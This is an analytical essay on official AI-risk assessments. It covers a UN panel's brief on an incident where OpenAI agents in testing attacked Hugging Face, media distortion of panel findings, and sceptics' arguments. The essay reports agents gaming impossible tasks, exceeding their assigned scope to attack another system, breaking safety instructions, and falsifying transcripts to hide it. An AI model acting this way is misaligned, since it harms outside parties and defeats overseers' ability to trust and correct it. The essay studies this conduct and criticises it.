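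The panel separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents, and it gives neither a probability nor a date for severe loss of control. It notes that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others dismiss such outcomes as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists (quoted in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*). The panel's longer July report left this disagreement out of its discussion of loss of control, so the hurried brief is more balanced on this point.

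In the brief, the panel reviews how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems. It presents their methods as options and makes no recommendations. It also observes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. This supports sharing incident reports across borders, but the panel leaves that conclusion to governments.

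### "Unravelling"

The press release contains a much bolder sentence: "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." The text before it is more cautious. The panel starts with what it calls the "default interpretation", that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. It then raises a graver concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, break safety instructions and conceal their actions. The panel writes that this "leaves open" whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

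In the next sentence, the panel turns that open question about future agents into a claim about the present. The claim also fits poorly with the default interpretation. If OpenAI neglected standard precautions, the incident is good evidence of what happens without them but weak evidence about whether they would have worked. To show that the traditional model was failing, the panel would need a case in which agents defeated properly applied safeguards.

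News outlets drew on the bold sentence for their headlines. *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites the press release as its source and keeps the words "leaves open", but omits the statement that the panel does not predict severe loss of control. *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026), from the Pakistani newspaper The News International, includes that caveat, but its headline extends a claim about one model of safeguarding to AI safety as a whole. *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (2026), from the American site Common Dreams, is the only one of the three to name OpenAI in its headline.

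The UN's own news service made a different mistake. Its story, republished by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), begins by saying that the panel called for changes to AI safeguards, although the panel had chosen to issue no recommendations. The claim probably comes from panel member Qinghua Lu, who is quoted in the press release as saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Members may hold such views personally, but a reporter on a deadline can easily mistake a remark in the panel's own press release for the panel's position.

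### The critics' reading: a corporate failure

Two weeks after the brief, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argued that the panel had presented a company's misconduct as a technical mystery about AI models. They asked why the panel picked this incident first, and why it treated the incident as a problem of *agents* at all. In their view, that choice assumes that something new went wrong, when the causes may have been familiar, such as insecure design, poor oversight and weak incentives to take care.

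The panel says it chose the incident because it is one of the clearest real-world warnings so far. The incident was also unusually well documented, which mattered because the panel had only a few weeks to write. Insecure design can explain how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them cooperated to do so or why they worked on hiding the evidence. The critics have a stronger argument about the effect of the choice. Opening the series with such a striking case may lead readers to think such cases are more typical than they are. Those who consider present harms more urgent would have preferred another subject.

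Outsiders cannot see how the panel made that choice, and the critics also complain about the panel's "structural opacity". This complaint is especially relevant here because Ahmed's allegations about donors concern backers of OpenAI, the company at the centre of the brief. However, readers can compare much of the factual account with the public reports by OpenAI and METR. The panel also promises to keep earlier versions available when it updates the brief, so readers will be able to see what it changes. The opacity makes it hard to judge what the panel left out or played down, but it is no reason to doubt that the events it describes happened.

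### Humanlike language

Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel's wording moves blame from the company to the model, as in a passage that says "agent activity caused" a piece of OpenAI's software to fail. In their account, harmful shortcuts became "the logical route" because the system had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and only weak rules, not because it malfunctioned.

The panel had anticipated some of this criticism. In a note in the brief, it explains that "goal", "seek", "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable, goal-directed behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. It also attributes that behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The critics hold a similar view, and the attribution partly answers Salvaggio's complaint that the panel's definition of AI leaves out developers.

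Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel does not stick to its own note. They cite three passages:

- The panel compares the agents' reasoning to motivated reasoning, a pattern from psychology. This is only a comparison, so it seems harmless.
- It implies that agents can recognise "a safety conflict". A reader can translate that into behaviour: an agent writes that an action breaks a rule, then takes the action anyway.
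- It writes that some agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward, for the benefit of the group. This is harder to defend, because it is a claim about motive.

The objection applies more strongly to the press release than to the brief. The release describes agents that "knowingly violate safety instructions" without noting that this is shorthand, and many more people will have read the panel's findings there or in the news. Earlier that month, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026) had made a similar complaint about the word "rogue", calling it an unhelpful comparison with people that suits headlines and hides the real issues.

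Part of this dispute is about evidence, because much of what investigators know about the agents' reasons comes from what the agents wrote before acting and in messages to one another. Tucker and colleagues hold that such text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context, so nobody should read intentions into it. They may be right about intentions, but the text can still be a good guide to behaviour. Agents wrote about falsifying their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Agents also wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks, and then joined in. Someone who had read these messages at the time could have predicted much of what followed.

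The critics' caution is more useful for the "sacrifice" passage. Some agents did run experiments that risked their own scores and produced information for the others, but the claim that they did so for the others' benefit is an interpretation based on the agents' own words.

### Liability or technical remedies

Tucker and colleagues would rather make companies pay for the damage they cause than search for a technical fix. The panel writes that neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly, so it discusses "defence in depth", or several layers of protection. Tucker and colleagues complain that it then concentrates on those same two measures. They argue that liability for corporate misconduct is already enough reason to act and does not depend on disputed claims about catastrophe.

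The panel does cover civil liability, which it calls an established way to place some of the costs of unsafe activity on those responsible. It lists three difficulties in applying liability to advanced AI: proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and dealing with losses too large for one firm to cover. Later legal commentary suggests that the panel was right to be cautious about existing law. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. Weil's argument also supports the critics, since it treats liability as worth reforming.

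For the July incident, the three difficulties look manageable. OpenAI has published an account of what its agents did, so causation is fairly clear. Its concession about early signals would be relevant to whether it took reasonable care. Hugging Face's losses were presumably well within what OpenAI could pay.

Catastrophes are a different matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $100 billion runs a test that has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

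0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion.

The company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

If the company considered only its own costs, it would spend at most $100 million to remove the risk, a tenth of what the risk would justify. Liability could therefore provide much of the incentive needed to prevent incidents like the one in July, but far less of the incentive needed to prevent the disasters that worry the panel most. Requiring insurance would narrow the gap only as far as insurers were willing to cover such sums.

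The panel could not recommend either remedy under its mandate, so this part of the critique is mostly about emphasis. A longer discussion of liability would have helped governments, which can change the law more easily than they can change how a company trains its models.

### Can both be causes?

Tucker and colleagues see the same pattern at other leading AI companies, and write that it is "not a case of misalignment; it is corporate misbehavior", but an incident can be both. The panel's explanation already includes poor security, because one of its three conditions is an environment that allows the harm. The critics describe agents that take harmful shortcuts because they have a fixed goal and no honest way to reach it, which is also a fair description of goal misspecification. OpenAI's training and tests rewarded a passing score, and the agents pursued the score. The agents can have done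 "exactly what" OpenAI built them to do and still have been misaligned, because misalignment means conflicting with what developers *intend*, and OpenAI did not intend an attack on Hugging Face.

Much of the dispute is therefore about blame. Calling the agents misaligned does not excuse OpenAI, because it chose the training methods as well as the security measures.

The evidence is mixed on whether these agents would have misbehaved with solvable tasks and clear rules. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, which suggests that the test was to blame. But the contents page of OpenAI's technical report attributes the intrusion primarily to an internal research model, and CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that it had trained this model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents, the two traits one would expect to matter most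 here. At least one agent declined to take part and described the attack as malicious, so the setting did not force every agent to join.

Even those who call the incident misalignment disagree about what kind it was. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies it as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal from its training, but the pursuit of a passing score looks more like misspecification of the reward. Developers would address misgeneralisation mainly with more varied training, and misspecification with a better reward.

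It may be impossible to say how much of the incident was due to each cause. Suppose that investigators measured how often agents join an attack under different conditions, and got these invented results:

| | Solvable task | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0% | 2% |
| Highly persistent model | 1% | 40% |

Replacing the persistent model with the ordinary one on impossible tasks cuts the attack rate from 40 to 2 per cent, so training seems responsible for 95 per cent of the attacks. Giving the persistent model solvable tasks cuts the rate from 40 to 1 per cent, so the test seems responsible for 97.5 per cent. The two shares add up to far more than 100 per cent because most of the attacks need both causes, so removing either one would prevent nearly all of them.

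To get real figures, investigators would need more access than OpenAI gave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks such an inquiry requires. Investigators should be able to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they could also run ablation tests, which means removing part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. With that access, they could look for results on which the two explanations differ:

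| Test | If the setting was the main cause | If trained goals were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same models tasks they can solve honestly | Cheating nearly stops | Cheating continues |
| Give the impossible tasks to a model without the training in persistence | It cheats about as often | It usually gives up |
| State plainly which systems are off limits | Agents comply | Agents carry on and conceal it |
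| Search the training data for similar conduct | It is rare, or earned no reward | It is common and earned rewards |
| Train again without those examples | Little changes | Misbehaviour falls |

Better security is desirable, but it would not show which explanation is correct. If OpenAI closes every gap and no further break-in follows, the agents' goals may never have been the problem, or agents with bad goals may no longer be able to get out. The panel similarly warns that stopping this activity does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents.

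The companies' own interpretations don't help much either. Tucker and colleagues suspect that AI companies present testing failures as startling machine behaviour to make their models seem powerful. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI for the opposite, treating the problem as "mostly prosaic" and quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI could gain from calling the failure prosaic, since that kind is easier to fix, or from calling it mysterious and therefore easier to excuse.

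The panel had the least independent evidence for its gravest concern, about how developers train agents, because METR's investigation left out the incidents during training. An inquiry with the access METR describes could provide that evidence. The brief is still an "advance unedited version", so the panel could take the results into account in a later version.

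## From report to press release to headline

In September, news outlets based headlines on one word, "unravelling", from a press release by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Coverage of the panel's *Preliminary Report* in July had a similar problem. Some outlets presented a sentence as the panel's conclusion even though it does not appear in the report's main text.

### One sentence on its way to the news

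The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in its report's executive summary that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". In its press release of 1 July, the panel (2026) also quoted its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who spoke of catastrophe instead. Reuters reporter Olivia Le Poidevin opened a story with Bengio's point but attributed it to the whole panel. Six days later, in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* on the technology site eWeek, Shein (2026) called Bengio's point the assessment's "startling conclusion".

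| Where | Wording | Whose claim |
|---|---|---|
| Report, executive summary | "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" | The panel's |
| Press release | Science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" | Bengio's |
| Launch briefing | "no known technical guarantees that AI will follow our instructions, norms, or laws" | Bengio's |
| Le Poidevin, first sentence | "no guarantees the technology will not cause catastrophic harm" | The panel's |
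| Shein, first sentence | "No one can currently guarantee the technology won't cause catastrophic harm" | The assessment's |

Breaking an instruction is usually far from catastrophic, as when an agent deletes a file its user wanted to keep. Bengio's version also covers harm "due to malicious users", and an agent that helps a criminal may be following instructions perfectly. So the sentence in the report and the one in the press release describe largely different dangers.

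Even so, Bengio's sentence follows from the panel's statement a few lines earlier that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". If such outcomes are possible, nobody can guarantee that they won't happen. But, as with the sentence about instructions, the lack of a guarantee doesn't show how likely the harm is. The main text does use the words "catastrophic harm" in a passage on AI agents, but there the panel is describing something that society should avoid building rather than reporting a finding.

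Le Poidevin's opening also left out a condition. Bengio was talking about what might happen "as capabilities continue to increase", but the opening reads as a statement about AI today. Three paragraphs later, Le Poidevin quoted Bengio's full sentence, and Shein did much the same. A careful reader of either story could work out who had said what, but only by reading past the first sentence.

Shein made two smaller mistakes. The first was dating the report to 6 July, the day the Geneva dialogue opened. The second was misquoting the panel as saying that countries depend on systems they can't "fully control". The panel wrote in the executive summary that countries cannot "fully adapt" such systems "to local context", which is a complaint more about usefulness than danger.

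### What the press release added

Reporters often work from a press release because they have little time. When the launch briefing began at 11 a.m. in New York, the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) had been online for almost five hours, and Moon's *UN Report Says Policymakers Are Struggling To Keep Up* (2026) had been online for three.

Bengio's most useful caveats came too late for Le Poidevin or Shein to include in their stories. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, he told reporters that there was no evidence of a plateau in AI progress but that companies could "hit a wall" as soon as the following month. He said some people in those companies thought AI might be designing its own successors within 18 months to two years, but called himself "agnostic" about that.

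The release was also firmer than the report about safeguards. In the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that evaluation methods and governance frameworks "are not keeping pace" with AI. In the release, it warns that current safeguards "cannot keep pace", and its website calls this the panel's central warning. Safeguards that are not keeping pace might still catch up if governments and companies invested more in them. The panel seems to think something like this is possible, since it calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

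Three other people quoted in the release also went beyond the report. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said that the risks "to our species" were too high. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, urged leaders to act "without delay". Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office coordinates the secretariat, said that AI can displace workers and widen inequality, and called both "independently verified". The panel had spent about a month and a half reviewing other people's studies, and it lists the effects on jobs among the subjects it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about.

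Guterres was free to recommend action, unlike the panel. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he drew "a single lesson" from the report and told governments, "Do not wait." He then handed over to the panel's two co-chairs, who spent much of the hour declining to recommend anything. A reporter who came away thinking that the panel wanted urgent regulation would have got that impression from Guterres's introduction.

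The co-chairs also published a personal message that was blunter than the report or the press release. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes their view that competition is leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated", and that AI is becoming "a weapon and a tool of domination". On the day of the launch, journalists could choose between the hedged report, the firmer press release and the co-chairs' more alarming message.

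Research on health news suggests that this choice of wording matters. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the underlying papers and with 668 news stories. In 40 per cent of the releases, the advice to readers was more direct than in the paper. When the release exaggerated the advice, 58 per cent of the news stories did so too, compared with 17 per cent when it did not. If every release had led to the same number of stories, about 70 per cent of the exaggerated stories would have come from exaggerated releases:

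0.4 × 0.58 ÷ (0.4 × 0.58 + 0.6 × 0.17) ≈ 69 per cent.

The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration. Press officers and reporters could each have exaggerated an exciting result independently. The study also concerned medicine, where a paper usually has one main finding. A report on the whole of AI gives an editor far more freedom to choose which finding to put in the headline.

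### Catastrophe, speed, inequality or benefits

In a convenience sample of thirteen English-language headlines about the July report, only two mention catastrophe. One is Shein's. The other is The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), which sits above a Reuters story and is close to the panel's own words, "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Though alarming, it is more faithful to the report than Le Poidevin's opening sentence.

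Other outlets led with the speed of AI's advance, including Engadget, in Moon's article, and The National, in Massoud's (2026) *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*. The Jerusalem Post ran Le Poidevin's text under a headline about AI outpacing science and policy, but titled the web page *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. That title is nonsense, and apparently a person or a piece of software produced it by combining "scientific understanding" with "catastrophic harm".

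The Irish Examiner's headline was about inequality, as was The News International's, *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026). Judged by the space the report gives each topic, inequality is a fairer summary than catastrophe. Three of the eight sections that set out the panel's main evidence are about the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries or its uneven spread, and one is about agents. Space is a poor measure of importance, though, and someone who read only these headlines would not learn that the panel had mentioned catastrophe.

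Euronews' *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (2026) covered both inequality and the time left to control AI. The panel writes in its report that the window for shared evidence standards and global oversight "remains open", and Ressa told reporters that "the window to act is open". She also said that it might close before the evidence was conclusive, so "narrowing" is a reasonable reading, though gloomier than either quotation.

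A second Reuters story, published in Hong Kong by The Standard as *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, is more reassuring. It starts with the benefits and correctly credits the remark about catastrophic harm to Bengio. It quotes the panel's statement that the potential benefits of AI "are enormous" but leaves out the condition that comes next in the report, "Deployed and applied thoughtfully", and goes straight on to the risks.

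Several of these headlines attribute the warning to the UN, although the panel states in its disclaimer that the report does not represent the UN's views. The mistake is understandable, since Guterres presented the report in person and endorsed its message. The headline of UN News' *‘The science is here’* came from him. The article separates Bengio's quotation from a list of the panel's own warnings, which includes the original sentence about agents and instructions. This was the clearest treatment of the sentence, although a subheading presents a choice between a "better world" and "catastrophic harm".

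The Irish Examiner and The News International also reported that the panel had proposed a shared framework for developing AI responsibly. The panel describes its report as a shared evidence base and says it does not prescribe policy, but the report does contain proposals. The panel states that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems, and that the most urgent shift in governance is from moderating content to regulating the design of systems.

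### Clifford's two years and Gladstone's sponsor

In June 2023, Matt Clifford, who was advising the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on AI, gave an interview to TalkTV. He said that threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks "could kill many humans, not all humans", given where he expected AI models to be in two years' time. Asked when computers might surpass human intelligence, he said that nobody knew and that two years was at the most bullish end of predictions.

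The headlines that followed described AI killing many people within two years. Clifford had said that models might within two years be able to help someone do this, but he had not predicted that anyone would. He objected publicly that the headlines did not reflect his view. He wrote that the risks were real and urgent, but that experts held a wide range of opinions and the nuance mattered.

Clifford's objection was fair, though the interview made the misreading easy. "Two years" came up in discussing both mass killing and superhuman intelligence, and a listener who combined the two would get something like the headlines. By June 2025, AI had not killed many people in a biological or cyber attack. That refutes the headlines if they are read as a forecast, but it is little evidence on whether Clifford was right, because his claim was about capability.

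Gladstone AI's study for the State Department became public in March 2024. The company wrote that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". TIME and CNN both reported in their headlines that the government had commissioned the study. A State Department official confirmed this to CNN but stressed that the study did not represent the views of the US government. The study carries a disclaimer to the same effect.

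The US government commissioned the study from Gladstone AI, but retellings often described it as the government's own warning. This gave official authority to some weak evidence. Gladstone AI had privately asked employees of AI laboratories how likely it was that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent. The company cautioned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, and the US government did not adopt the study's proposed limit on computing power.

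### The steps at which meaning shifts

Similar changes recur in other coverage of official AI assessments:

- A condition disappears. The panel's doubling time of four to seven months comes from one study of the length of "certain software tasks". Le Poidevin applied it to AI's "task complexity" in general, and Shein to the tasks that agents can handle. Abdulla (2026), in *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control*, kept both the single study and the limit to software, but widened the sentence about instructions into a headline about human control.
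- A possibility turns into a forecast, as with Clifford's two years. The reporter need not add a false word. It is enough to put the date next to the deaths and leave out what the date referred to.
- One person's view becomes the panel's. Guterres said "my message to governments is simple". Abdulla, writing for the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, printed "our message", which a reader could easily take to include the scientists.
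- Independent advice becomes official policy. In January 2025, an Associated Press story in Newsday described the first full *International AI Safety Report* as "backed by 30 countries". Those countries had nominated advisers, and none had approved the text.
- A cut makes a warning milder. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Ressa as saying "The risks ... are too high". The missing words are "to societies, to security, and to our species".

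Readers can mistake a possibility for a forecast even when the reporter hasn't exaggerated it. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that people tend to use "can" for the most extreme outcome in a range, while those who hear the word think the outcome is fairly probable. If this holds for AI, many people who hear an expert say that AI can cause a catastrophe will think one is fairly probable, even if the expert meant only that it is conceivable.

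Standard terms for probability help less than one might hope. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave people in 24 countries sentences from climate reports, in 17 languages, and asked what probabilities the authors intended. The answers were consistently closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Readers who make this mistake will overestimate events that experts call "very unlikely" and underestimate those they call "very likely", so a report on rare disasters can seem too alarming and a report on probable harms too reassuring.

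Budescu and colleagues also found that when they printed the numerical range beside each term, readers came closer to the intended meaning in every sample. Reporters who covered the UN panel in July could not print such ranges, because the panel had given none for "no scientific guarantees" or "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

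## The argument that catastrophe is neither near nor likely

Some AI researchers think warnings of catastrophe exaggerate the danger. Some of them doubt that AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will arrive soon, and others doubt that it would be so dangerous if it did. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, doubts both. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

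The chance by 2030 of a catastrophe that only much more powerful AI could cause is the chance that such AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Suppose one sceptic puts these chances at 50 per cent and 2 per cent, and another puts them at 5 per cent and 20 per cent. Both estimate the overall risk at 1 per cent. If such AI appeared tomorrow, the first sceptic's estimate would rise to 2 per cent and the second's to 20 per cent. A breakthrough in AI capabilities is therefore stronger evidence against sceptics who doubt the timing than against those who doubt the danger.

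Most doubters are answering AI companies or other researchers, not the official panels. In October 2026, for example, LeCun was replying to company leaders who wanted to slow AI development. Two of them, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, helped with an official assessment, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. But the doubters dispute premises on which the panels' warnings depend.

### Powerful AI spreads slowly

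Kapoor and Narayanan published the best-known version of the argument about timing in April 2025, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. What they reject is the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species. They restated the argument that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), and it has four steps:

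- AI affects society through a long chain of causes, from a new method to a product, then to early users, and finally to institutions that reorganise around it.
- Each link has its own speed limit, such as the time people need to learn a tool or change a law, and better AI does not remove these limits.
- Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it.
- Societies therefore have time to notice problems and adapt, even if capabilities advance quickly.

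*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, gives an example of the chain from method to adaptation. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. The early adopters are individuals who use the editor to make simple apps, and the adaptation would be a world of highly personalised software.

Most of the evidence in the guide concerns how little people used the AI they already had. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. In a 2024 survey, about 12 per cent of American doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan also point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

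Those figures are old, and people have since adopted AI somewhat faster than forecasters expected. But by Todd's account, AI was still doing less than 6 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, so the economic part of the argument has held up well.

AI's success in mathematics does not undermine this part either, because Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". When a disappointing OpenAI release made some readers more sympathetic to their view, they told those readers that they had misunderstood it. In their view, a breakthrough the next day should not count against them.

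The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes six of the essay's claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including that advanced AI would spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on AI progress. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity to people wanting it to be true. That may explain why people believe the argument, but it doesn't show the argument is wrong.

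A better objection is that slow adoption limits benefits much more than it limits harm. A hospital system gains from AI only when thousands of staff change how they work, but an attacker can do damage alone. Suppose that 100 million people have access to a model that can find software flaws, and that one in a million of them, or 100 people, wants to use it for an attack. If only 1 per cent of people learn to use the feature, and attackers learn no faster than anyone else, one attacker can still use it. Slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI may take just as long to repair its software.

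An incident in 2026 weakened the claim that harm arises only on deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used the most capable model involved. In their September essay on such incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they paid too little attention to the risks of developing and evaluating AI. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity because they underplayed its "jaggedness", meaning how much better it is at some things than others.

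Kapoor and Narayanan have also revised their view of safety. Their case had always relied on *control*, which means restricting what an AI system can do, whatever its goals. In 2025 they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough, but a year later they wrote that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem". They still think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that an extra dollar does more good in control research than in alignment research. But they now say people will be able to control more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in doing so, and they describe themselves as cautiously optimistic.

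Another difficulty is that AI companies adopt their own products very quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Anthropic reported its model Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. If the danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research, how long hospitals and airports take to adopt AI matters little. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because many limits on an AI system are external and it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. This is plausible for drug development, which needs clinical trials, but less convincing for software research, where the main external limit is computing power.

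Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis, the idea that trouble will grow gradually, still holds up after the events of 2026. They point out that the misbehaviour of agents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Society reacted fiercely to fairly small damage. A single episode like this supports the hypothesis but does not prove it, and the next generation of agents may hide its traces better. Kapoor and Narayanan also credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies, so the adaptation they are counting on depends partly on people who expect the worst and say so loudly.

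### The probabilities are too unreliable to use

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that anyone can say how likely an AI catastrophe is. In their July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that none of the three ways to estimate an event's probability works for human extinction by AI.

- *Past cases.* An insurer can price a car policy because millions of similar drivers have had accidents. AI has never wiped out a species like ours, so there is no reference class, meaning no set of similar cases to count.
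- *Theory.* Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Researchers have no agreed theory of how advanced AI would behave.
- *Judgement.* People may trust a forecaster who has often been right before. But nobody has a track record on events that have never happened, and success at predicting ordinary events may not carry over.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years, and also as putting the existential threat at more than 50 per cent. The higher figure has no date attached, so the two do not strictly conflict, but a government could hardly plan with both. Hinton shared a Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who also disagree with each other. LeCun has no concerns about extinction, while Bengio says that humanity is "losing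 control" of AI and needs guardrails like those for nuclear weapons, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). The spread of views among these three suggests that expertise in the field is not enough to produce a reliable figure.

People who predict a technology well do not seem to be better at predicting its consequences. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-created *AI 2027*, wrote an essay predicting what the world would look like in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. In official forecasts too, accuracy about capabilities has had little to do with accuracy about harm.

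The UN panel accepts much of this argument, which is why its September brief gives no probability. Neither the panel nor the doubters know how likely catastrophe is, but they disagree about what should follow. The panel does not find the uncertainty reassuring, while Kapoor and Narayanan worry that officials will mistake a guess for a measurement and adopt drastic policies because of it.

The argument that such figures are unreliable also gives doubters only limited support. If nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe, doubters can conclude that the risk is unknown, but not that it is low. LeCun's lack of concern is itself a judgement that the probability is close to zero, and it has no better reference class behind it than Hinton's 10 per cent.

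How much the unreliability matters depends on the price of the precaution. Suppose that a measure would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. It is worth its cost if

probability × 0.5 × $1,000 billion > cost.

The measure pays for itself at a cost of $1 billion if the probability is above 0.2 per cent, and at a cost of $100 billion if it is above 20 per cent. A minister who has heard estimates from 0.01 to 20 per cent could reasonably buy the $1 billion measure, which is worth its cost over most of that range, but would need a much better estimate to justify the $100 billion one. Unreliable probabilities are therefore a strong objection to costly policies such as a long halt in development, but a weak one to reporting incidents or testing models before release.

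Kapoor and Narayanan reach much the same conclusion. They recommend resilience, which means preparing institutions to absorb and react to harms that nobody can foresee, instead of relying on what they call the "false comfort of prediction". They also think finding policies that both sides can support matters more than agreeing on beliefs. The panels could accept nearly all of this without withdrawing any of their warnings.

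### Studies often fail to show that AI adds to the danger

People could plan a biological attack or break into a computer before chatbots existed. A claim that AI makes such crimes more dangerous is therefore a claim about *marginal risk*, the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that warnings about open models should be judged by marginal risk, and found that most studies of misuse did not measure it.

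Biological weapons are the main example. Because the early uplift studies found little or no effect, doubters correctly conclude that the warnings were stronger than the evidence supported at the time.

But a small study that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose that 10 per cent of novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone and 20 per cent complete it with AI. With 25 people in each group, a standard statistical test would detect the difference less than one time in five. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need about 200 people in each group. A run of small studies without a significant result is therefore roughly what one would expect whether AI was useless to an attacker or doubled the success rate.

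The doubters' premise weakened when Anthropic later found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help on substitute tasks. But this is a single result from a company that sells AI, and the public cannot use the models in that form. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. This is some evidence that people want such help, but it does not show that they would have succeeded.

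Even a large uplift would not make a catastrophe likely. If the chance of a catastrophic biological attack in a given year were 1 in 10,000 without AI, doubling it would make it 2 in 10,000. That increase could easily justify heavy spending, because so many lives would be at stake, but an attack in any one year would still be improbable. Nothing that happened in 2026 removed the practical obstacles to such an attack. The premise that still stands is that studies of novices do not show that a biological catastrophe is near.

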